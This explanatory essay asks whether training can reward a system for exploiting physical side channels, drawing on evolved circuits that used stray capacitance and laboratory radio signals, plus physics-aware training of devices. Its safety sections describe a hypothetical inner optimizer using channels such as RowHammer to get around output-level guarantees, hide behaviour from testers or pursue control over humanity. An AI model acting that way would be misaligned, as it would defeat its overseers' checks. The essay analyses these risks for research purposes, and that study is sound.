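# Selection on physical hardware and on digital abstractions: when training rewards the exploitation of side channels

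## The question, and what digital abstraction, side channel and training signal mean

Machine-learning systems and evolved electronic circuits both come from a search guided by a score. When the score comes from measuring a real device, the search can reward any physical effect that raises it. In one experiment, it rewarded a circuit for picking up radio waves from nearby computers. A neural network's score usually comes from a calculation whose result doesn't depend on radio waves in the room, so it seems that training could never reward a network for exploiting such physical effects.

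Whether that is true depends partly on the hardware and partly on the training method. The answer matters to AI safety researchers because many of the guarantees they would like to give about a system cover only its outputs.

### How a computer turns voltages into symbols

A wire in a computer carries a voltage that can take any value within a range and varies with temperature, manufacturing differences and the electric fields of neighbouring wires. Programmers ignore this and treat the machine as manipulating exact, discrete symbols. Engineers call that description the digital abstraction.

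The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) start with a machine that has no digital abstraction. It represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt, and passes this signal through a chain of circuits that copy or invert it. Each circuit adds a small error, and the picture blurs as the chain gets longer. Later circuits can't distinguish the error from the signal, because a slightly wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different brightness.

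Digital circuits solve this problem by distinguishing only two values. A voltage below a lower threshold means 0, a voltage above an upper threshold means 1, and between them is a "forbidden zone" where designers guarantee nothing. Each logic gate (a small circuit that computes something like "and" or "not") must also meet stricter voltage limits on its output than on its input. In the notes' worked example, an inverter outputs at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 3.5 volts for a 1, but it accepts anything up to 1 volt as a 0 and anything from 3 volts as a 1. The next gate can therefore read the correct value despite half a volt of noise on the wire, and its own output again meets the stricter limits, so small errors don't accumulate from gate to gate.

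Time needs similar treatment, because gates take a moment to settle and some paths through a circuit settle later than others. Memory also requires feedback, with an output looped back to an input. Two inverters in a ring will hold a 0 or a 1 indefinitely, but they can also hover for a while at a voltage in between. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) describes the standard remedy, a shared clock. Storage elements called registers copy their inputs only when the clock ticks, and designers make the interval between ticks longer than the slowest path needs, so the registers don't record voltages that are still settling. Main memory holds each bit as charge on a tiny, leaky capacitor, so circuitry reads and rewrites the charge every ten milliseconds or so. Many servers also store extra check bits, which let the hardware find and repair a bit that has flipped anyway.

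The digital abstraction holds only while designers follow certain rules. They must allow no feedback loops outside the clocked storage elements, never let two gates drive the same input, and keep a register's input from changing close to the clock tick. Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, deliberately dropped most of these rules. He used an evolutionary search to configure an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic cells and wiring are set by a string of configuration bits. He used no clock and allowed feedback loops. He wrote that the gates in the resulting circuits were "not being used to 'do' logic". They worked as amplifiers of continuous voltages, which is what gates physically are.

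By contrast, training a neural network on an ordinary computer changes the network's weights, which are numbers that the processor reads and multiplies. It never changes the processor's wiring, so normally no choice of weights can push a gate into the forbidden zone.

The symbols are exact, but the arithmetic still differs from textbook mathematics. Networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which has finite precision, so it rounds results and can turn very small values into zero (underflow). Rounding follows a fixed rule, so it is part of the digital abstraction. A search could still exploit it in ways the network's designer never intended, without any unusual physics.

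### Side channels, inward and outward

Security engineers think of side channels mainly as leaks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *side channel* describes an attacker who infers a secret from a program's running time, memory use, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* adds sound. For questions about training, we need a broader definition, in which a side channel is any route by which a computation affects the world, or the world affects it, other than its declared inputs and outputs.

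In the outward direction, every computation changes its surroundings by drawing current, warming the chip and taking a certain time to finish. Some effects are more targeted. In the RowHammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory cells rapidly and repeatedly until charge leaks from neighbouring rows, flipping bits that the program had no permission to write.

In the inward direction, the surroundings change the computation, as when a radio wave reaches an unshielded circuit or a cosmic ray flips a bit. This is much harder to get on a digital machine, because the result has to depend on something besides the declared inputs, and the thresholds, clocks and check bits exist to prevent that. Programmers call variation between runs with identical declared inputs nondeterminism. A program's results can contain information about its surroundings only if there is such variation, and even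 then they may contain very little, since a randomly flipped bit gives a program almost no information about where it is.

An exploit is a way of scoring well that depends on a feature of the test set-up that the designer did not intend the system to use. Some exploits use a side channel, but many do not need one, such as those that rely on a bug in a simulator's physics.

### What different training methods take from a score

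The training signal is the number that determines how training changes a system, together with any derivative of that number. Depending on the field, people call the number fitness, reward or loss.

An evolutionary algorithm scores a set of candidates, keeps the best and varies them to make the next set. It selects candidates only by their scores, regardless of how they achieved them. Thompson used intrinsic evaluation, which means scoring a candidate circuit by building it in real hardware and measuring it.

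Evolution strategies (ES) usually work on one set of parameters at a time. The method tries many random perturbations of the parameters, compares their scores, and moves the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well. In effect, it uses only the scores to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest.

Backpropagation instead calculates the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus to the operations that the program declares between the weights and the loss, working back from the loss. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) gives the example of a model with a million weights, where nudging each weight separately takes a million and one runs, but backpropagation takes only one forward pass and one backward pass.

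Byrnes also argues that if a network stumbled on a side-channel trick such as RowHammer, backpropagation would be as likely to drop it as to keep it, while trial and error "would absolutely keep it and improve it". This is because the derivative follows only the operations that the program declares, and nobody declares "flip a bit in the next row of memory" as an operation. He presents backpropagation as an improvement on trial and error but not a complete fix, because a flipped bit could still corrupt the gradient calculation.

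Policy gradient methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards. The network samples an output according to its own probabilities, and the method then makes that output more likely in proportion to the reward it received. The method differentiates only the network's probabilities. The reward is just a number, which could come from a simulator, a human judge or a stopwatch. A policy gradient method therefore trains the network with gradients but can reward anything that trial and error can.

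People also perform outer-loop selection, choosing among whole trained models, settings or designs by their measured performance. Even a network trained only by backpropagation has usually undergone some outer-loop selection, though these choices are far fewer and coarser than the steps of a training run.

Whether training can reward the use of a side channel depends on whether it optimizes a measured score, which includes any physical effects on the measurement, or a formula that someone wrote down. The choice between evolution and gradient descent does not settle this. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows that a simple algorithm of mutation and selection follows the gradient in expectation when the mutations are small. With larger mutations, the two methods can behave differently. The post *gradient descent is not just more efficient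 genetic algorithms* imagines a network with two identical copies of a component and a check that ruins the output whenever the copies disagree. A random mutation will almost always alter only one copy, so selection leaves both unchanged, while gradient descent changes both together. This difference affects how the search moves, but not whether the score it optimizes is measured or calculated from a formula.

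### Why promises about outputs depend on the answer

An output-level guarantee is a promise about a system stated only in terms of its outputs. For example, one such guarantee is that whenever the system receives a stop instruction, it outputs a halt and nothing else. An engineer might prove this or test it on many inputs, but the guarantee is useful only if the system has no other important effects on the world.

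Suppose that training has produced an inner optimizer, a search process that arises inside the trained system and pursues an objective of its own. If it can affect the world only through the system's outputs, a guarantee about those outputs covers it along with the rest of the system. If it can also control an outward side channel, it could satisfy the guarantee while altering the memory of another program on the same machine. An inward side channel could hide behaviour from testers, who vary only the declared inputs. A system whose behaviour also depended on the timing of its hardware could pass every laboratory test and then act differently on another machine.

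This dependence appears in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which argues that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. One of the arguments it answers goes back to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which warns that a superintelligence will look for causal pathways to its goals other than the ones its designers had in mind. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, a very good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, so it may contain a goal-directed part, a "subagent", which would see that gaining control over humanity helps with almost any goal. They reply that on a perfectly built machine the subagent could not affect the outside world until the computation had finished and produced an output. They grant that real machines are not perfect and may have side channels, so their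 defence has to rest on what the subagent would come to believe about its own actions.

### Existence, reward and discovery

Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three questions: whether a side channel exists, whether training rewards its use, and whether a capable system could find and use it without that reward.

The answers can differ for the same machine. A chip in a data centre gives off heat throughout a training run, so an outward channel exists, but warming the room does not improve the loss. A system might still use a channel even if training does not reward it for doing so. Byrnes offers a human comparison: some people take seriously the idea that they live in a computer simulation, and a few may try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right about the simulation, their attempts arise from a general habit of modelling the world and acting on the model, without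 any reward aimed at producing them. Byrnes suspects, as a hunch, that a pure predictor would need to make a bigger leap to behave this way. A commenter on his post objected that a behaviour can arise as part of the simplest solution to the training task even when nothing selected for it.

Cohen and Hutter argue in more detail that discovery is unlikely. They compare two models that the subagent might form of its actions. In the simpler one, an action affects only the calculation in progress. In the other, an action also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth and, through that computer, the rest of the world. Both models fit the subagent's experience as long as no action has had a visible effect outside the calculation. By Occam's razor, the subagent settles on the simpler model, so it has no reason to look for side channels and never exploits one.

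They consider the obvious objection that to imitate people well, the subagent must understand Earth, which contains the computer it runs on, so it should already have the larger model. They answer that knowledge of Earth covers what that computer in fact does, but choosing between actions requires a model of what *would* follow from each of them, including those not taken. The subagent therefore also needs a link from each possible choice to the state of a particular machine, which knowing the physics does not supply.

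The argument depends most on its premise about experience. Cohen and Hutter defend this premise by citing the work engineers do to make hardware robust under normal activity. That defence seems reasonable for a predictor with a calculated loss. It is much weaker for a system trained by acting on real computers and collecting measured rewards, because its training included many examples of its actions affecting the world. So although discovery and reward are separate questions, the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. The appeal to Occam's razor is also a judgement about what is simple for learned systems, which Cohen and Hutter support with reasoning but no experiment.

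### Four kinds of training run

What a training run can reward depends largely on whether the method uses scores alone or also derivatives, and on whether the score comes from a physical measurement or a calculation.

| | Physical measurement | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|
| **Derivative-free selection** (evolutionary algorithms, ES, outer-loop selection) | Circuits evolved on real chips. Any physical effect that raises the measured score can earn reward. | Evolution inside a simulator, or ES applied to a network's weights. Simulator bugs and rounding can earn reward; outside physics counts only if it changes the calculated number. |
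| **Gradient training** (backpropagation, policy gradient) | Networks trained on physical devices, and reinforcement learning with rewards measured on real computers. The result depends on whether the measurement itself drives the update. | Ordinary networks with a calculated loss. Backpropagation follows the declared operations; a policy gradient can still reward bugs in a simulator. |

The evolved circuits are in the top left of this table and today's large neural networks are mostly in the bottom row, so applying a lesson from one to the other needs an argument. A system can also move between cells during training. Developers first train language models by backpropagation on text, with a calculated loss, and often then use reinforcement learning on tasks where the model writes and runs programs. If the reward depends on how fast a program ran, it includes a physical measurement.

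## Evolved circuits scored on real chips and transistors

Much of the evidence that a measured score can reward physical side effects comes from circuits that Adrian Thompson and his colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved on real hardware in the 1990s. Their best-known circuit distinguishes between two tones. Popular accounts get some of the facts about it wrong, and the details matter for judging which physical effects the score rewarded.

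### A tone discriminator without a clock

Thompson set the task of distinguishing a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The output was to hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting ticks between rising edges, and one with a resistor and a capacitor could use the known time they take to charge, but Thompson provided neither. The circuit had at most 100 logic cells, each reacting within a few nanoseconds, to tell a period of 1 millisecond from one of 0.1 milliseconds. Those periods are about five orders of magnitude longer than a cell's reaction time, and many people thought the task impossible.

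The chip was a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 by 64 cells, and the experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, computes a simple logic function of them, and passes on either the result or a neighbour's signal unchanged. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits, the "genotype", described a whole candidate circuit. The algorithm could try any string without damaging the chip, because the chip's internal connections run one way only and can never join two outputs.

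The genetic algorithm began with 50 random strings. For each new generation, it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the top string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. It spliced two parents together at a random point 70% of the time, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

To score a candidate, a desktop PC reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in an order that changed every time. An analogue integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading i for each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness was

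| k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

where k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs as much as possible between the tones. The bars mean that either tone may produce the high output, and the best circuit did in fact swap from one arrangement to the other partway through the run.

The two odd constants block an exploit. A bare wire from input to output copies the square wave, which is high for half the time at either frequency, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, by about 0.7% judging from the constants. When Thompson set both constants to 1, useless circuits that merely copied their input earned a small score, and evolution got stuck on them. The search rewarded this flaw in the measuring instrument before it rewarded any strange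 physics inside the chip, and it stopped only because Thompson noticed the effect, measured it and chose constants that cancelled it.

A change in scoring also pushed the experiment towards analogue behaviour. Early attempts failed because the score registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so small improvements went unrewarded. A score based on the average voltage rewarded them, but it also gave credit to circuits that were not behaving digitally at all.

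The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored just above zero because of noise. By generation 220 the best circuit was copying the input to the output, with a ripple on top that was faster than the chip can make logic transitions. Around generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and by generation 2,550 the waveforms would have looked, Thompson writes, "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect on the oscilloscope at generation 3,500, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. At five seconds per candidate, the experiment took two to three weeks.

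### Cells that mattered without a wire to the output

To find out which parts of the final circuit contributed to its behavior, Thompson first traced every path through wires and cells that could lead to the output. About half of the cells and wires were not on any such path, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect the output.

He then tested this by clamping cells, or forcing a cell's function to give a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the fitness again. If performance fell, it released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. Repeating this built up the largest set of cells that could be clamped at once without reducing performance. In the top-left corner, the effect of each clamp was too small for the program to detect, but the effects added up. There Thompson watched the oscilloscope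 for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

The working circuit consisted of 32 cells. Some had no wired path to the output, yet clamping them still impaired the circuit. Clamping most of these caused only occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output responded to a change of tone. One cell at the bottom right had two live signals passing through it on their way elsewhere, and its own function output was not connected to anything, but clamping that function severely degraded the circuit.

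Thompson concluded that these cells must influence their immediate neighbours through something other than the ordinary wiring. He suggested the shared power-supply lines or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. In light of later tests, the cells seem to make fine adjustments to the circuit's timing. All of them lie on or beside the path of signals whose exact delay affects the output, and changing those delays in a simulation disturbed the output in much the same way as interfering with the cells did.

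While the input is high, the whole circuit, including the timer, settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stays there. Probes and power measurements found no activity during that time. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this behaviour. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between neighbouring parts.

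So the circuit relied on at least one physical effect that no logic diagram includes. The clamping tests are good evidence for this because they involved intervening on the physical device and measuring the consequences, but they are much weaker evidence about the mechanism.

### Heat, cold and a different patch of silicon

With no clock, the circuit's only reference for time was the behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature. During evolution, the chip had stayed within five degrees of 31 °C. At about 31 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. The test tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, were well outside the range in between, where the output flickered. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the frequency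 boundaries. When the chip was hot, the output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 10 kHz tone, and when it was cold, the output jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The fittest circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations in the new region, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved that population back to the original region, its fittest circuit also did worse, and another performed perfectly.

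The evolved circuit therefore did depend on one patch of silicon, but this dependence was easy to overcome. A 7% loss could still rule a circuit out as a product, because its output would presumably be wrong some of the time. However, the population already contained variants suited to other silicon, and a short period of further selection was enough to produce a good one.

The popular version is more dramatic than Thompson's paper. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* says the chip used 37 of its 100 gates, and five of its cells had no connection to the rest. sowbug (2012), in *On the Origin of Circuits*, reproduces the full passage, which adds that disabling any one of the five left the chip unable to tell the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells and reports a severe effect for only one of the unconnected ones. The passage also says the configuration did not work reliably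 on other FPGAs of the same type. The paper mentions that possibility as a concern but describes only moving the configuration within one chip. A later trial on a second chip did find worse performance, so the claim is roughly right, though it doesn't come from the original experiment. Damn Interesting's remark that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how the circuit worked is out of date, because the later analysis explained most of the circuit. The main gap is the physical basis of the timer.

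### Oscillators from ten transistors

Paul Layzell evolved circuits from even simpler parts. He built the Evolvable Motherboard, a triangular grid of electronic switches that can connect the components plugged into it in any combination. A PC can set all the switches in under a millisecond. The switches are themselves semiconductor devices with a little resistance, capacitance and inductance, so they can become working parts of the circuit even though they were only meant to connect its components.

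The aim was an oscillator running at 25 kHz, built from ten transistors and no capacitors. As Bird and Layzell explain, a loop of logic gates will usually oscillate without much persuasion, but a network of transistors does so only at precise operating voltages that chance is very unlikely to produce. Layzell's first trials rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and they confirmed the difficulty. With almost no candidate oscillating, selection had nothing to work on. He therefore also rewarded output amplitude on its own, even if the output was only noise. The score became

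a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and a otherwise.

Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The fraction f_min / f_max divides the lowest frequency among those samples by the highest, so a signal with a steadier frequency scores higher. The last bracket is largest when f equals the 25 kHz target. The constant k comes from the converter that turned frequency into a voltage for the PC to read.

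The 60 Hz cut-off kept the score from rewarding mains hum, the 50 Hz signal that British wiring gives off. Layzell had foreseen that the surroundings could supply an oscillation in this way.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. They had difficulty explaining how the circuits work. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real circuit did not oscillate.

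Layzell's frequency converter also prevented aliasing, in which a device that samples a signal too seldom mistakes a fast oscillation for a slow one, as when a wheel seems to turn slowly on film. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from a Bell Labs project, describes oscillators evolved on FPGAs that closely approximated their target frequencies by aliasing a harmonic, a multiple of the target. They satisfied the score without oscillating at the frequency it was meant to measure. Their frequencies also depended on the temperature and on the individual chip. Running the transistors below their specified voltage often produced more and better solutions. Manufacturers do not guarantee clean digital behaviour at such voltages, so here the search did better in conditions where the digital abstraction has less support.

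### The evolved radio

Some of Layzell's unsuccessful runs also produced high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that these circuits did not oscillate stably. They put out signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling to look like a good oscillation.

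The scoring rule helps explain how this could happen. Because any amplitude earned reward, early selection favoured amplifiers. An amplifier with nothing connected to its input will amplify whatever reaches it, and a laboratory full of computers has plenty of stray signals. If one of those signals held its frequency for 2 milliseconds, the circuit also earned the second part of the score. After that, any change that made the circuit pick up the signal more strongly would have counted as an improvement.

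A radio needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the aerial's faint signal. Nobody had supplied either, but the copper tracks of the printed circuit board acted as the aerial, and they led into the circuit through an open ("off") programmable switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. An engineer would treat an open switch as no connection, but it was a suitable input for a weak radio signal.

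Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance by observing how the circuits responded to a person nearby. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose. It stayed up while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed, as it would in an electrometer, an instrument that detects static charge. Their explanation of where the signal came from is more of an inference. They write that it "seems" some circuits had amplified signals from the air, and they report no trial with the PCs switched off. This is still the most plausible explanation, because the circuits could not sustain a stable oscillation of their own and did respond to electric fields.

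In earlier experiments, Layzell had also found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. The circuits had evolved to use the oscilloscope's impedance of 10 million ohms as a path to 0 volts. This explanation is better established than the radio explanation, because a simulation worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. When Layzell loaded the circuit again, it ran whether the iron was on or off, provided the PC set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that this particular sequence left behind some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that started the oscillation. Disconnecting the iron presumably sent a small disturbance through the supply,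 which stopped a circuit that could not restart itself.

In this case the circuit depended on how the test procedure prepared it, although the experiment was not designed to make the order of preparation matter. Every candidate had gone through the same preparation, so selection did not favor circuits that could work without it.

### Whether a simulation could have produced the radio

Bird and Layzell argue from the radio that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of any novel sensor, one that responds to a feature of the environment that the organism or device had not used before. Anyone who writes a simulation must specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor, and they leave out whatever they think is irrelevant to keep the computation manageable. Simulated evolution can therefore use only the interactions between device and world that were specified before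 it started.

They name three conditions under which selection can shape a new sensor. The device must be situated in the physical world, and its parts must have no fixed functions and be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. By their count, only one earlier device had met all three, an electrochemical "ear" that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of metallic iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Because the threads conducted better than the solution, each one changed where current flowed next. Pask rewarded the system with more current, which allowed more growth, but did not specify what form the growth should take. The threads were also sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of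 the dish. After about half a day of training, he had a structure that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew other structures that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

Pask's device had no population or genotype. Its results came from a single piece of matter changing under reward, so training a physical device with gradients might have similar results.

The argument about simulation holds for channels that the simulation leaves out. If no equation in the program connects radio waves to a transistor, no simulated circuit can earn reward for receiving radio waves. Conversely, in the oscilloscope case, the simulated circuit worked once someone knew to include the instrument in the model.

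Simulated evolution can also find solutions its author did not have in mind. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, evolved an oscillator entirely in simulation. They gave each of 100 logic gates a fixed delay, drawn at random between 1 and 5 nanoseconds. The target was a 1 kHz square wave. The best circuit in the first random population oscillated at about 18 MHz. After 40 generations the best ran at about 4 kHz, roughly 4,500 times slower. It worked by beating, in which two trains of pulses at slightly different frequencies combine to give a much slower rhythm. When Thompson and colleagues drew new random delays for the gates, the behaviour disappeared and the circuit was no better than a random one.

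So the circuit had come to depend on the accidental properties of one particular device, much as the tone discriminator had, even though this device was simulated. The delays were included as a crude stand-in for manufacturing differences, and the circuit evolved to use them. The simulation determined which properties the circuit could respond to, but not how it would use them.

The word "practically" also matters in Bird and Layzell's claim, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of electromagnetic fields could in principle contain a radio that nobody had planned. Its author would need to model the board's tracks, the open switches and the computers across the room, and would have little reason to do so without already suspecting that they mattered. Simulator bugs are another exception because they add interactions that nobody specified, but they give a simulated creature no information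 about the laboratory.

An experiment can also be physical in one part and simulated in another, so whether its score is open to unplanned physics has to be judged separately for each part. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, evolved circuits on a real chip with 16 by 16 configurable transistors to steer a small robot by sight. During evolution, the robot and its arena were simulated, and the program exchanged sensor readings and motor commands with the chip as voltages. Selection could therefore reward any physical quirk of the transistors, but not a feature of the real arena that the simulator omitted. The controllers then worked in the real robot without further changes.

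### Scoring the same circuit under varied conditions

A circuit that works on only one chip at one temperature is of little use to an engineer. In 1995, before the tone discriminator existed, Thompson and colleagues proposed that any property that must not matter to the finished circuit should be varied during scoring. An experimenter could change the temperature or supply voltage between tests, test each candidate on several nominally identical chips, or shift and rotate the design on a single chip.

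After the tone discriminator, Thompson planned to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different manufacturing batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all of them. Testing on many chips need not take longer than testing on one, since the chips can run in parallel.

In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) developed the plan into an apparatus called the Evolvatron. He started from the final population of the tone experiment and continued evolution on five FPGAs, kept at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate: temperature, power supply, packaging, output load, position on the chip and differences in manufacture. A degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five. Thompson and Layzell (2000) pursued the same problem in *Evolution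 of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. Garvie and colleagues later used a smaller version of the idea, evolving control circuits that worked in several areas of their transistor array.

Scoring each circuit on five chips penalizes circuits that rely on effects that vary from chip to chip. Suppose that a circuit gains from an unusually large capacitance in one corner of one chip. The trick fails on the other four chips, so a circuit that does without it gets a better combined score. But varying the chip does nothing to discourage circuits from using an effect that occurs on all five because of how the manufacturer lays out every chip of that type. Thompson and colleagues expected this and wrote that even circuits with the required tolerance could exploit detailed hardware characteristics much more than conventional designs do.

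Robustness of this kind therefore covers the conditions that the experimenter varied, and perhaps some others by luck. It does not restore the digital abstraction. If Layzell had tested his circuits on five motherboards in the same room, all five would have received the same radio signals. To remove the reward for using those signals, he would have had to move or shield some of the boards, or switch off the PCs for some of the tests, which would have required him to think of radio first.

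### Repeating the work on modern chips

Research on evolving analogue behaviour in FPGAs nearly stopped after the 1990s. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) attribute this mainly to Xilinx's decision to discontinue the XC6200 series, for which it had published the meaning of every configuration bit. Manufacturers then began to keep their configuration formats secret and encrypt them, so an evolutionary algorithm could no longer edit a circuit bit by bit. This became possible again after outsiders reverse-engineered the format of a cheap FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and published it in 2015.

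Whitley and colleagues used a block of 96 cells on this chip, again without a clock. Each of these modern cells has 864 bits of settings, far more than a cell on the XC6216, and loading a circuit took about 3.5 seconds. To keep the search manageable, they switched off most of the settings and let evolution control only which neighbouring signals a cell received and which logic function it applied to them.

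Before evolving anything, they checked how much individual chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, a chain through every cell in the block, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model under the same conditions. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Evolution can exploit such differences when a circuit has no clock to mask them.

The first evolved circuits had the easy goal of making the output voltage change as much as possible from one sample to the next. Fitness rose over 100 generations, which confirmed that the method works on the new chip. The second goal, modelled on an earlier experiment by Thompson, was to produce pulses at a set frequency. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the fitness was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the count.

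The best circuit reached the maximum fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that its output stayed high and dipped briefly at irregular intervals. Each return from a dip counted as a pulse. Over repeated samples, its frequency missed the target by up to 100 Hz in either direction. Whitley and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that one second of testing may be too short to enforce a regular rhythm. The score also had no term like Layzell's f_min / f_max, so a circuit with the right number of unevenly spaced pulses could score as well as a true oscillator.

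They then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

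These failures are more severe than any Thompson reported when he moved his circuit to a new region of its chip. But the comparison is loose, because the task, the chip and the kind of move all differ, and the transfer test used a single circuit that was unstable even where it had evolved. Still, the study makes it unlikely that the original findings were peculiar to one discontinued product, since evolution on a current, mass-produced FPGA again produced circuits that depended on the chip and temperature used to score them.

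Whitley and colleagues had not reproduced the most famous result, Thompson's tone discriminator, when they published, though they were still working on it. Someone should repeat Thompson's experiment now that open-source FPGA tools have made it easier, according to *Circuit Shorts*, a column in the trade magazine Elektor. The evidence that some cells influenced the output without any wire to it, and that a timer kept time while the circuit was still, therefore comes from detailed tests of one circuit on hardware that Xilinx no longer makes.

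## Gradient training on physical devices

An evolutionary algorithm selected Thompson's and Layzell's circuits, and their scores came from measuring real hardware. Either the algorithm or the measurement could explain why the circuits came to depend on stray capacitance or radio waves. To separate the two explanations, we can look at devices that are also scored by measurement but trained with gradients. Engineers build such devices mainly in the hope that they will use much less energy than digital chips.

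In a physical neural network, an optical, mechanical or analogue electronic system does at least part of the computing, and physical settings such as voltages can replace weights. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes devices that copy the mathematics of an ordinary network, operation by operation, from devices that do not. A grid of memristors (components that keep the resistance they are set to) is the first kind, because the currents flowing through it multiply a list of numbers by a matrix. Other designers abandon this correspondence and train whatever transformation the device's physics performs. This is closer to Thompson's approach, since nobody decides in advance which physical process will perform the computation.

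### A crystal, a metal plate and a transistor

Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, trained an optical, a mechanical and an electronic device, none of which resembles an ordinary network. In the optical device, a laser pulse passes through a crystal that mixes its frequencies and gives off blue light. The brightness of one part of the pulse's spectrum encodes the data, and the brightness of the rest is trainable. The spectrum of the blue light is the output, and using it as the data for another pulse adds another layer. The mechanical device is a metal plate that the experimenters shook with a varying force while a microphone recorded its vibrations. The electronic device is a small oscillating circuit built around a transistor.

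A five-layer version of the optical device used 12 numbers describing the frequencies in a recording to identify which of seven vowels a speaker had pronounced. It was right on 93% of a test set of only 49 vowels. All three devices also classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The plate reached 87% accuracy and the transistor circuit 93%. The crystal reached 97% with the help of a digital first stage, which reached about 90% alone. When Wright and colleagues replaced the plate with a step that passed signals through unchanged, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, so the plate did most of the computing.

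These are easy tasks. A simple linear program solves the vowel problem almost perfectly and does about as well on the digits as the plate did. The training method matters more here than the scores.

### How physics-aware training works

No software can differentiate a metal plate, so backpropagation cannot work on the device directly, and nudging each setting in turn would take far too many measurements on a large device. Wright and colleagues instead split the work between the device and a digital model of it. They call the method physics-aware training. It repeats four steps:

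1. **Forward pass.** The real device receives the input x and the settings θ, and the experimenters measure its output, y = f_p(x, θ). In a network with several layers, this measured output becomes the next layer's input.
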